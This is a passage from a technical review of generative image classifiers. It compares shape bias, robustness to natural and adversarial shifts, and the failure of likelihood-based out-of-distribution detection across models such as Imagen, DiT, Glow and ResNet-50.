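People choose the shape 96% of the time on average, with individuals ranging from 92% to 99%. Most discriminative networks favour texture, whereas Imagen's shape bias was 99%.

Shape bias is calculated only from the answers that match a picture's shape or texture. If a model names the shape for 300 of 1,000 pictures, the texture for 100 and something else for the remaining 600, its shape bias is 75%, but it named the shape in only 30% of the pictures. High shape bias therefore does not imply high accuracy.

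Another measure, error consistency, shows whether a model and a person tend to be wrong about the same images. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the images. Error consistency measures agreement beyond this level. If they agree on 88% of the images, error consistency is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33.

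The table shows some of the results. CLIP is a network that learns to match images with captions and does not model the images themselves. ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained on four billion images.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
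| Parti | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| ViT-L, trained on ImageNet-21K | 42% | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Imagen and Stable Diffusion came close to human accuracy overall, although nobody had trained them to classify. But all three generators were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, which they also had trouble generating. Imagen also did badly on high-pass images, which keep fine detail and remove the broad areas of light and dark. Imagen's errors matched people's more closely than any other model's did, but people still agreed with one another much more than with Imagen.

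The table does not show that generative classifiers are generally more accurate on altered images. ViT-L was slightly more accurate than Imagen despite a shape bias of only 42%, and ViT-22B was clearly more accurate than Imagen. Parti was almost as biased towards shape as Stable Diffusion, but hardly more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. CLIP became more accurate with 80 prompts even though its shape bias fell from 80% to 57%. Generative classifiers do differ in their human-like preference for shape, but this preference is a poor predictor of robustness.

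### Web data and diffusion noise

Two features of the generators besides their modelling of images could explain these results. One is the training data. Generators of this kind learn from very large collections of captioned web images, which are likely to include sketches, silhouettes and paintings. Such pictures are unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet photographs but may be familiar to Imagen. CLIP, which also learned from captioned web images but does not model the images, matched Imagen's accuracy of 0.71 when it used 80 prompts.

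Jaini and colleagues also tested two image-captioning models trained on nine billion image-text pairs. Both had a higher shape bias than most discriminative models, but lower than the three image generators. The researchers interpret this as a sign that generative modelling may help. But a captioning model learns p(text|image), so it generates text rather than the image it has to recognise. Its shape bias could equally come from the captions or the amount of data.

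The other possible cause is the noise in diffusion training. Random noise hides fine texture more than broad outlines, so a network trained on noisy images may learn to rely on outlines. Across the models, shape bias had a correlation of 0.59 with accuracy on blurred images. To test the idea, Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with diffusion-style noise. The network remained discriminative, but its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when the test images were noisy too.

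Noise alone can therefore produce much of the preference for shape. It did not improve accuracy, which stayed almost the same with noise in training only and fell from 0.56 to 0.43 with noise in both training and testing. Parti reached a shape bias of 92% without diffusion training, so a high shape bias does not require noise. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that their models differ in size, image resolution, training data and text encoder, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one factor. A fair test of the generative objective would train both kinds of model on the same images and captions.

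### Snow and cartoons

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, removed the difference in data by again using the version of DiT trained only on ImageNet. Their benchmark changes images gradually, so that a test can include both light and heavy snow. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and trained a small set of additional weights for each combination of class and shift. With θ as the generator's original weights, the altered generator has weights

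θ* = θ + s · θ_shift,

where a larger s produces a stronger shift. The additional weights act only in the later steps of generation, so the layout of the picture stays roughly the same as the snow gets heavier.

The full benchmark has 14 shifts and 192,168 images, but diffusion classifiers are so slow that Dünkel and colleagues tested DiT on only about 12,000 of the images. This subset covers 100 classes and two shifts, snow and cartoon style, at four levels of severity. The team compared DiT with two ViTs on the same images. One had ordinary supervised training, and the other was a masked autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of images before it is fine-tuned on labels.

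| Model, trained on ImageNet | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| DiT as a generative classifier | 0.106 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.07 |
| Masked autoencoder, fine-tuned | 0.05 |

DiT lost 10.6 percentage points on average, about twice as much as the masked autoencoder, and the gap widened as the shifts became more severe. The supervised ViT was a weak baseline because it had the worst relative robustness on the full benchmark among the five architectures of similar size that Dünkel and colleagues compared.

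The main weakness of this evidence is that the test images are generated, which Dünkel and colleagues accept can bias the results. The unshifted images are generated too, so measuring the drop in accuracy cancels any constant effect, but not one that grows with the shift. The filter that removed images no longer showing the right class could also bias the results. It relied on CLIP and DINOv2, which are not diffusion models, so it may have kept images that networks of their kind classify more easily. Still, the generated shifts must have something in common with real ones, because fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on the generated images together with ImageNet photographs raised its accuracy on the real images of ImageNet-R from 27.3% to 37.6%.

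A loss of accuracy also does not measure effective robustness. Two shifts are too few to show that diffusion classifiers are less robust in general, but they do contradict the claim that modelling p(x|y) makes a classifier more robust to every natural shift.

The result need not conflict with the gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the shifts are in-support. Cartoons are different because their flat colours and black outlines may not appear in the photographs used for training. A cartoon probably has a low likelihood under every class, and training on photographs does little to make the ratio between these low likelihoods accurate. This explanation is an inference that Dünkel and colleagues did not test.

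### What an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen so that a classifier gets the input wrong. For an image x with label y and a classifier f, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε keeps the change too small for a person to notice. In a common test on CIFAR-10, no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is accuracy on the attacked images. An attacker fits the perturbation to a particular classifier, unlike a corruption such as snow, which is the same for every classifier.

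Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard method of attack. It computes how the classifier's loss L would respond to a change in each colour value, takes a small step that raises the loss, and repeats. If the total change exceeds the limit, the projection Π brings it back:

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇L) ),

where α is the size of the step. The most widely used defence, adversarial training, runs such an attack during training and teaches the network to classify the attacked images correctly. This is expensive, so a model that was robust without it would be valuable.

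### From digits to photographs

The idea that generative classifiers might resist adversarial attacks comes partly from analysis by synthesis, in which a program recognises an image by finding the class whose model best reproduces it. In 2018, Schott and colleagues applied this to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using variational autoencoders to model p(x|y). According to Chen and colleagues, this classifier was more robust to such attacks than discriminative models.

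A simplified version of the method shows why this could work. Let d_y(x) be the distance from the image x to the closest image that the model of class y can produce. If an attacker moves x by a distance ‖δ‖, each d_y(x) changes by at most ‖δ‖. Suppose the closest "7" is 2 units away and the closest "1" is 5 units away, a gap of 3 units. Moving the image by 1 unit can bring it at most 1 unit closer to "1" and take it at most 1 unit further from "7", so the gap shrinks by at most 2 units. The attacker therefore has to move the image at least 1.5 units to change the answer from "7" to "1".

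The guarantee covers changes up to half the difference between the image's distances to the two closest classes. Digits are simple, so a model of "1" cannot produce anything close to a typical "7", and the difference is large. In a photograph, most of the distance may come from leaves, fur and shadows that none of the class models reproduces exactly. If the distances for two classes were 9.0 and 9.1, the guarantee would cover only 0.05 units. This fits the results of Fetaya and colleagues, whose classifiers were robust on digits but failed completely on CIFAR-10. The label contributes very little to the likelihood of a photograph, so maximum-likelihood training does little to keep the classes far apart.

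As one remedy, Chen and colleagues describe adding a discriminative term to the training objective. This strengthens the link between image and label and improves classification, but makes the model worse at generating images. The classifier's accuracy also no longer comes from generative training alone.

### Diffusion classifiers and guaranteed bounds

Diffusion models revived the robustness claim for photographs. Huanran Chen, Dong and colleagues reported adversarial robustness in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023), then obtained guaranteed bounds on it in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024). Huang, Chen and Lin explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) that combining a diffusion classifier with randomised smoothing can provide such bounds.

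Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the leading class wins on a fraction p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, then no perturbation shorter than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed radius r is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Diffusion models suit this method because their training already requires them to work with noisy images.

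The guarantee holds against every attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented, but the radius is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation of length 0.32, spread evenly, changes each value by about 1.5 steps out of 255. Changing every value by 8 steps gives a length of 1.74, which is far outside the radius.

Certification is also slow, because the model must classify each noisy copy separately. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences often either take much longer to run or are less robust to actual attacks than adversarially trained networks.

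### Why the attack has to fit the defence

Without a guarantee, the evidence for robustness is that known attacks fail, but an attack can also fail because it does not suit the classifier. Diffusion methods are particularly hard to judge because they add fresh random noise to every input. The PGD attack calculates the best step for one draw of the noise, but the classifier answers using another.

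An adapted attack averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called "expectation over transformation". If the useful part of the gradient has a strength of 1 and each draw adds random variation of 5, a single draw is almost useless to the attacker. Averaging 100 independent draws reduces the variation to 0.5, so the useful direction stands out. Huang and colleagues report that adapted attacks have often broken defences based on randomness, which is why RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, excludes such defences. It also excludes defences that run an optimisation loop for each input.

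Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, show how much the choice of attack can matter. They added noise to each image, passed it through a frozen diffusion model trained without labels, and trained a small classifier (a "head") on the model's internal features. This tests diffusion as pretraining, without adversarial training, rather than as a generative classifier. AutoAttack, in the last column, is a standard combination of several attacks.

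| Classifier on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ViT | 97.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Diffusion features, linear head (noise step 30) | 77% | 49.2% | 5% |
| Diffusion features, attention head (noise step 50) | 81% | 34.1% | 46% |
| Diffusion features, attention head (noise step 90) | 73% | 39.4% | 56% |

The linear head looks fairly robust under PGD but fails almost completely under AutoAttack. The attention heads do better under AutoAttack than under PGD, which is suspicious because AutoAttack includes APGD, a stronger relative of PGD, and succeeds on an image if any of its attacks does. A classifier without randomness should therefore be no more accurate under AutoAttack than under APGD alone on the same images. Yet the attention head at noise step 90 scored 44.4% under APGD and 56% under AutoAttack. Randomness in the classifier is a likely reason,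 though differences in the test images could also contribute.

Huang and colleagues tested the attention head at noise step 50. A simple attack adapted to account for the randomness reduced its robust accuracy from 46.0% to 17.3%, which leaves some robustness but much less than the original figure suggested. They also tested frozen diffusion features with the noise held fixed. These features resisted very small perturbations better than a normally trained network did, but still needed adversarial training to be competitive. Yagoda and colleagues had already said that their method performed below the best adversarially trained networks, and presented it as an alternative that needs less compute.

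A diffusion model's features can also help train an ordinary classifier. Huang and colleagues trained a network adversarially while also training its internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model. With a million generated images added to the CIFAR-10 training data, matching the features raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.35% to 64.09% and clean accuracy from 91.12% to 92.32%. The final classifier uses no random noise, so it avoids the problem with randomness.

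They then tested whether training on noise alone explained the gain from diffusion features, as it might explain shape bias. They trained the same type of encoder to predict labels from noisy images and used its features in place of the diffusion features. Robust accuracy was 62.62%, below the 63.35% achieved without either set of features. This is the best evidence here that learning to remove noise improves robustness in a way that learning to classify noisy images does not. However, the gain from diffusion features is under one percentage point and depends on adversarial training.

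### Adversarial robustness and natural shifts

A classifier that resists adversarial perturbations may still fail under natural shifts, because natural changes are usually much larger. Brightening every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the full range moves the image a distance of 5.5, about 17 times the guaranteed radius of 0.32 in the smoothing example. The guarantee therefore does not cover the brightened image, although most people would still recognise it easily.

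Taori and colleagues found that, across their ImageNet classifiers, robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. Adversarially trained networks did show effective robustness on video frames, but they also had lower accuracy.

The evidence for generative models is less direct because none of these studies tested the same diffusion classifier under both adversarial attacks and natural shifts. Masked autoencoders provide a partial comparison. They lost less accuracy than a supervised ViT on snow and cartoon images, but Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which masked autoencoder pretraining did worse than supervised pretraining after adversarial training. That work attributed the difference to the masked autoencoders' stronger reliance on fine detail. Diffusion features rely less on fine detail, which probably helps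 against adversarial perturbations, but DiT did worse than both ViTs on snow and cartoons.

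## Why likelihood fails to flag unfamiliar inputs

A classifier that fails on cartoons does less harm if something warns its user that cartoons are unlike the training photographs. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed using a low p(x), the density a model assigns to an input, as the warning. A model's density must integrate to 1, so putting high density on the training data leaves less probability for other inputs. The warning works for some unfamiliar inputs, but others get higher densities than familiar inputs do, so a likelihood threshold would reject the familiar inputs first.

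### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea on Glow, a normalising flow. A flow converts an image into numbers with a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, by a series of reversible steps, which makes it possible to calculate the likelihood exactly. They trained Glow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and then measured the likelihood of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They did the same with Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey images of clothing, and the handwritten digits of MNIST. The results are in bits per dimension,

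−log₂ p(x) / d,

where d is the number of values in an image (3,072 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN). A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Its training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns a higher likelihood to SVHN house numbers than to its own training images. SVHN images score 1.075 bits per dimension better than new CIFAR-10 images, or about 3,300 bits for a whole image. A Glow trained on SVHN itself scores house numbers at 2.057 bits per dimension, only a third of a bit better than the model trained on CIFAR-10.

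A model trained on SVHN correctly assigns a lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN. But models trained on CelebA or ImageNet also assigned a higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers than to images like those they were trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and stopping training early would not help either, since SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training.

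A common measure of detection is the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random foreign input as more foreign than a random familiar one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured an AUROC of 0.083 for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would raise this to 0.917, but it would lower the AUROC on random noise from 1.000 to 0.

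### A worked Gaussian

The same thing can happen with a model that is exactly right. Let the training data have d = 1,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true log-density is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2,

which depends only on the squared length ‖x‖². For samples from this distribution, ‖x‖² averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Now take foreign inputs whose features have a standard deviation of 0.5. Their squared length is about 250, so their log-density is higher by

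(1,000 − 250) / 2 = 375 nats,

where a nat is the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. If the features were pixels, the foreign images would have half the contrast of the training images. The model would practically never generate one, because 250 is nearly 17 standard deviations below the average. The density is highest at the centre, but the region around the centre has so little volume that almost no samples fall there.

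The example also reproduces the asymmetry. A model fitted to the low-contrast data has a log-density of −2‖x‖² plus a constant, so it assigns the high-contrast samples a log-likelihood 1,500 nats lower than that of the low-contrast samples.

SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN has a smaller variance in all three colour channels. For a version of Glow that changes volumes by the same factor for every image, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated SVHN's advantage in average log-likelihood as

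(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ².

The three numbers are the differences in variance, the α's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the simple distribution. No choice of weights can make the expression negative. The approximation is crude because it replaces the log-density with a quadratic around the average image, but it correctly predicts that moving pixel values towards mid-grey raises the likelihood for both datasets.

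Variance describes which images get a high likelihood, but researchers still disagree about why. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists typical sets, estimation error and low-level image features as competing explanations.

### Typical sets

If foreign inputs can have too high a likelihood, a detector could look for unusual values in both directions. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, base such a test on the typical set, which contains the inputs that satisfy

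| −log p(x) − H | ≤ ε.

Here H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over samples from the distribution, and ε is a small tolerance. In the Gaussian example, the typical set is a thin shell at a distance of √1,000, or about 32, from the centre. The centre has the highest density but lies outside the typical set.

Their test averages −log p(x) over a batch of images and compares the result with the average on the training set. It flags the batch if the difference is larger than in 99% of batches of held-out familiar images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and 100% of batches of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of familiar batches. But a deployed classifier usually has to judge inputs one at a time.

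The test failed on some datasets even with large batches. It flagged only about 20% of 150-image batches from CIFAR-100, whose classes are more like those of CIFAR-10. When Glow was trained on CelebA faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images had almost the same distribution as those of new faces, so no test based on likelihood alone could separate them. People easily tell faces from trucks, so an atypical likelihood is at most part of what makes an image unfamiliar.

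Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also consider the choice of the typical set arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, a typical sequence of 100 tosses has about 75 heads, so the single most probable sequence, 100 heads, is outside the typical set. Replacing one of the 75-head sequences in the set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. Yet a test based on the new set would classify 100 heads as familiar and the removed sequence as unfamiliar.

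### Smooth images and neighbouring pixels

House numbers, digits on black backgrounds and plain grey squares are easy to predict pixel by pixel. Serrà and colleagues measured this simplicity by how much a standard lossless compressor could shrink an image. Across 12 datasets, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. Compressed size alone would therefore have detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the generative model.

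They also took images of random noise and averaged the pixels in larger and larger blocks. The likelihood rose at every step, which they attribute to falling complexity. But averaging 2 × 2 blocks of independent pixels also halves their standard deviation, as in the Gaussian example, so lower contrast could also explain the rise.

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) attribute this failure to the background of the input. In a PixelCNN-type model trained on Fashion-MNIST, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its proportion of black pixels, and digits have more black around them than clothes do. They found a similar effect in bacterial DNA, where a sequence's likelihood depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which can be the same in bacteria that differ in other ways.

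*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examines the layers of normalizing flows to explain this failure. Each layer changes some of the pixels using a prediction from the others, and the likelihood is high when these predictions are accurate. When the pixels are split in a chessboard pattern, a layer can predict each pixel from its neighbours. A flow trained on images of clothing did this just as well for digits. When the researchers split the image into top and bottom halves, so that neighbours were mostly unavailable, the first layer encoded one half in the other and later layers decoded it, which also worked on digits.

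These findings are consistent, because a smooth image compresses well, has a lot of plain background and has pixels that resemble their neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues add evidence about the cause. They improved detection by narrowing the networks inside the flow's layers, which limits how much information a layer can pass on. Detection also improved when they trained the flow on high-level features extracted from the images instead of on pixels.

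A flow must account for every pixel, but it can do much of this without representing what the picture shows. This weakens the argument that a generative model cannot rely on a shortcut.

### The choice of coordinates

Density depends on how the input is measured. If brightness x runs from 0 to 1 with density 2x, an image with brightness 0.9 has density 1.8 and one with brightness 0.3 has density 0.6. If a camera records y = x³ instead, the density of y is 2/(3x), which is 0.74 for the first image and 2.22 for the second. Recording y instead of x reverses the order of the two densities, even though the images and their probabilities are the same.

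Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, conclude that even with a perfect density model, identifying unfamiliar inputs by their low density requires further assumptions. Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of coordinates cannot move an input into or out of the support, the set of inputs the distribution can produce. If images of house numbers lie outside the support of CIFAR-10, their true density is zero in any coordinates.

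The choice of coordinates also cannot explain all the failures. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues tested gives each possible image a probability rather than a density, so relabelling the pixel values would leave those probabilities unchanged. This model still gave images of house numbers higher probabilities than images like those it was trained on.

### Estimation error

Zhang and colleagues think that the models assign the wrong likelihoods to the house-number images in SVHN. They argue that nobody would expect to draw such an image from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples, so a perfect model would give it a likelihood of zero.

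A very small error can cause this failure. Suppose there are 1,000,000 familiar images, all equally probable, and 10,000 foreign ones. If a model moves slightly more than 1% of its total probability from the familiar images to the foreign ones, each foreign image becomes more probable than any familiar image, although the model generates a foreign one only about once in a hundred samples. The average log-likelihood of familiar images falls by about 0.01 nats, from −13.82 to −13.83. With 100 foreign images instead of 10,000, moving slightly more than 0.01% is enough, and the average falls by about 0.0001 nats. Maximum-likelihood training therefore penalizes the error very little.

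Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow can learn to give one dataset a high likelihood and another a low one when explicitly trained to do so. Zhang and colleagues repeated this with PixelCNN++ and found that it did not lower the likelihood of familiar images. Ordinary training evidently does not select the solutions that detect unfamiliar images.

A more accurate density model can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution, so they knew the exact density of every image. They then partly trained a second Glow on samples from the first. With CelebA as the unfamiliar data, the exact density had an AUROC of 0.96, while the partly trained model had 0.98. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partly trained flows detected unfamiliar data at least as well as fully trained ones, and usually better.

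*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives a one-dimensional example in which a wrong model detects unfamiliar inputs better than the true density does. Familiar inputs follow N(0, 1) and unfamiliar ones follow N(2, 1). The true density assigns the same likelihood to −2 and +2, and its AUROC is 0.855. Using a model wrongly centred at −2, which assigns lower likelihood to high values, raises the AUROC to 0.921.

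Zhang and colleagues accept that such cases can occur when the two supports overlap, as they do here. They believe that the supports of real image datasets do not overlap, but admit that nobody can test this. The Gaussian example shows only that a perfect model can fail, and the counting example that a nearly perfect one can, so neither establishes what happens with photographs. The flows trained to separate two datasets are better evidence, because they show that these models don't have to produce the usual ranking.

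### Repairs and their limits

Most repairs compare the likelihood with a second quantity that has the same bias. Ren and colleagues train a background model on copies of the training data in which they have replaced some values at random, usually 10–20% of them. If an input consists of a background part x_B and a meaningful part x_S, independent of each other, the log-ratio of the two models is

log [ p(x_B) / p₀(x_B) ] + log [ p(x_S) / p₀(x_S) ],

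where p₀ is the background model. If both models describe the background equally well, the first term is close to zero. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for digits against clothing, and from 0.095 to about 0.93 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. On DNA from bacteria discovered after 2016, it raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755. The best detectors based on classifiers reached about 0.70 there.

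Serrà and colleagues use the input's compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, as the second quantity. Their score is the model's bits per dimension minus L(x), and a high score indicates an unfamiliar input. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, using this score raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 on SVHN but only from 0.582 to 0.736 on CIFAR-100.

A change that helps a model detect one kind of unfamiliar image can make it fail to detect another. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared detection methods on a variational autoencoder trained on Fashion-MNIST, and the table gives some of the AUROCs.

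| Foreign images | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| LSUN scenes | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Because the paper introduces a rival method, there was no reason to tune these ones carefully, but some trade-off is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues proved that for any detection score there are foreign distributions on which it does no better than chance. For instance, samples from a round two-dimensional Gaussian can each be moved to a fixed diagonal line without changing their distance from the centre. The results look quite different, but their densities under the original Gaussian have the same distribution as before. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites more recent proofs that detection is not learnable in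 general without assumptions about the foreign data.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Newer generative models have the same bias. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) cites evidence of it in diffusion models and confirms it for rectified flows, a related type of generator. Many diffusion-based detectors therefore use reconstruction error. They add noise to an image, let the model remove it and measure how far the result is from the original. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) points out that a model may reconstruct unfamiliar images at least as well as familiar ones. It combines reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the network's internal features are, and reports an average gain of about 6 AUROC points over the strongest earlier methods tested.

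*SCOPED* (Barkley, 2025) combines the slope and curvature of the log-density and tests whether the result is unusual for familiar data. It beat most other diffusion-based detectors and nearly matched the best, with about a tenth as many runs of the network.

Whether such methods beat detectors built on discriminative features depends on the data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that DiT can fail catastrophically at detection and rejects generative models as a principled solution. For molecular complexes, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) found that a diffusion-based detector did better than a test of a discriminative model's stability, but the discriminative model's internal features may have been more informative on some kinds of shift.

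Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) defend likelihood as a detection method in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. They used a diffusion model to calculate the likelihood of features from pretrained encoders instead of pixels, and matched the best current detectors. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' result for flows. Likelihood seems to work when another network has already discarded most of the pixel detail, so the success is partly due to that network.

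Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, corrects a flow's ranking of inputs by disturbing each input more strongly the less it resembles stored training data. The correction worked even when the flow received only noise in place of the image, so in that case the detection must come from the comparison with the stored data.

### What the failure means for classification

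Errors common to all classes cancel in a generative classifier, as in the earlier example of the beach photographs. Let e_A(x) be the error in the model's log-likelihood under class A, and e_B(x) the error under class B. The model's log-ratio is then

log [ p(x|A) / p(x|B) ] + e_A(x) − e_B(x).

When a generative classifier compares the densities of an input under two classes, a change of coordinates cancels because it multiplies both densities by the same factor. The advantage of a smooth background also cancels if the background is equally likely under both classes. The high likelihood of house-number images therefore does not contradict the good results of generative classifiers on Waterbirds and CelebA.

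Errors that differ between classes do not cancel, and even small differences can matter. SVHN's likelihood advantage over CIFAR-10 is about 3,300 bits per image. If an error of that size differed between two classes by just 0.1%, the odds between them would change by a factor of about ten.

Such errors can also be harmless until the data change. Suppose that one core feature averages +1.5 in class A and −1.5 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1. There are also 1,000 background features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both classes. The model is right about everything except that it puts the standard deviation of the background at 0.99 in class B. The background then adds

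−1,000 ln 0.99 − ½ (1/0.99² − 1) ‖x‖²

to the log-odds of B, where ‖x‖² is the squared length of the background. On familiar inputs, with ‖x‖² near 1,000, this is about −0.1, which hardly matters. If the standard deviation of the background falls to 0.5, ‖x‖² is about 250 and the sum becomes +7.5. A typical core feature of +1.5 contributes only 4.5 in favour of A, so the model now assigns a typical member of A to class B. The true p(y|x) has not changed, since the background never carried any information about the label.

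The low-contrast inputs have log-densities about 375 nats higher than familiar ones, so a system using a likelihood threshold would accept them and misclassify most members of class A, whereas a typicality test would flag them.

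## What pretraining can and cannot repair

Generative pretraining affects the final classifier only through the weights that fine-tuning starts from. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that pretrained weights help a model extrapolate to inputs unlike the fine-tuning data but do not correct biases in that data.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues drew the rule from a contrast between two shifted test sets. They used 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet to fit the trend between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy under each shift. They then measured the effective robustness of 55 pretrained networks fine-tuned on ImageNet, meaning how far their shifted accuracy lay above that trend. Some pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of the ImageNet classes. On ImageNetV2, none exceeded 1.80 percentage points,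 although the largest had a billion parameters and had been trained on two billion captioned images.

Many of these networks had learned from labels or captions rather than by modelling images, so the rule is about pretraining in general. Whether a generative objective does better than others is a separate question.

### What the starting weights determine

A theorem about logistic regression motivates the rule. With labels y = ±1 and weights w, the margin of an example is y w·x, and each step of gradient descent on the log-loss changes w in proportion to

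Σ y x / (1 + e^(y w·x)),

which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Suppose that all of these inputs lie in a subspace W, for example because some feature is always zero. Every step then also lies in W, so the part of w perpendicular to W never changes. It has no effect on the training loss either, because its product with every training input is zero. Inside W the loss is strictly convex and has at most one minimum. Cohen-Wang and colleagues assume that this minimum exists, and prove that gradient descent with a suitable step size ends at

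ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to W),

where w* is the minimum inside W and w_init the starting weights. The data alone determine w*. Pretraining can therefore change the classifier's output only on inputs that lie partly outside W.

Their example of cats and dogs can be reduced to two numbers per photograph. Let x₁ be +1 indoors and −1 outdoors, and let x₂ be 0 by day and 1 at night. All the training photographs were taken by day, cats and dogs are equally common, and 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. Whatever the starting weights, training gives x₁ a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of "cat". It never changes the weight on x₂, because x₂ is 0 in every training photograph. Suppose this weight happens to start at −3 in a model trained from scratch, but pretraining on photographs from all hours has set it to 0 in another model.

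| Test photographs | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Day, same settings as in training | 90% | 90% |
| Day, settings reversed | 10% | 10% |
| Night, same settings as in training | 50% | 90% |
| Night, settings reversed | 50% | 10% |

On night photographs, the model trained from scratch subtracts 3 from every score and always answers "dog". The pretrained model treats night photographs like day ones, which is an improvement as long as cats are still photographed indoors. If the settings are also reversed, the pretrained model does worse than the one trained from scratch, because it applies the same shortcut to night photographs.

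The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum, but it has none when some weights classify every training example correctly, because making those weights larger always lowers the loss. Large networks can usually fit their training labels in this way. In the linear model, the weights inside W then keep growing while the part from pretraining stays the same size, so pretraining matters less and less on inputs that lie partly inside W. Deep networks also change their internal features during training, which the theorem does not cover.

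### Artificial shifts and natural ones

To test the rule on deep networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made four altered versions of ImageNet. Two of the shifts are in-support:

- Spurious tint: half of the training images have a tint specific to their class and the rest a random one. All the test images have random tints.
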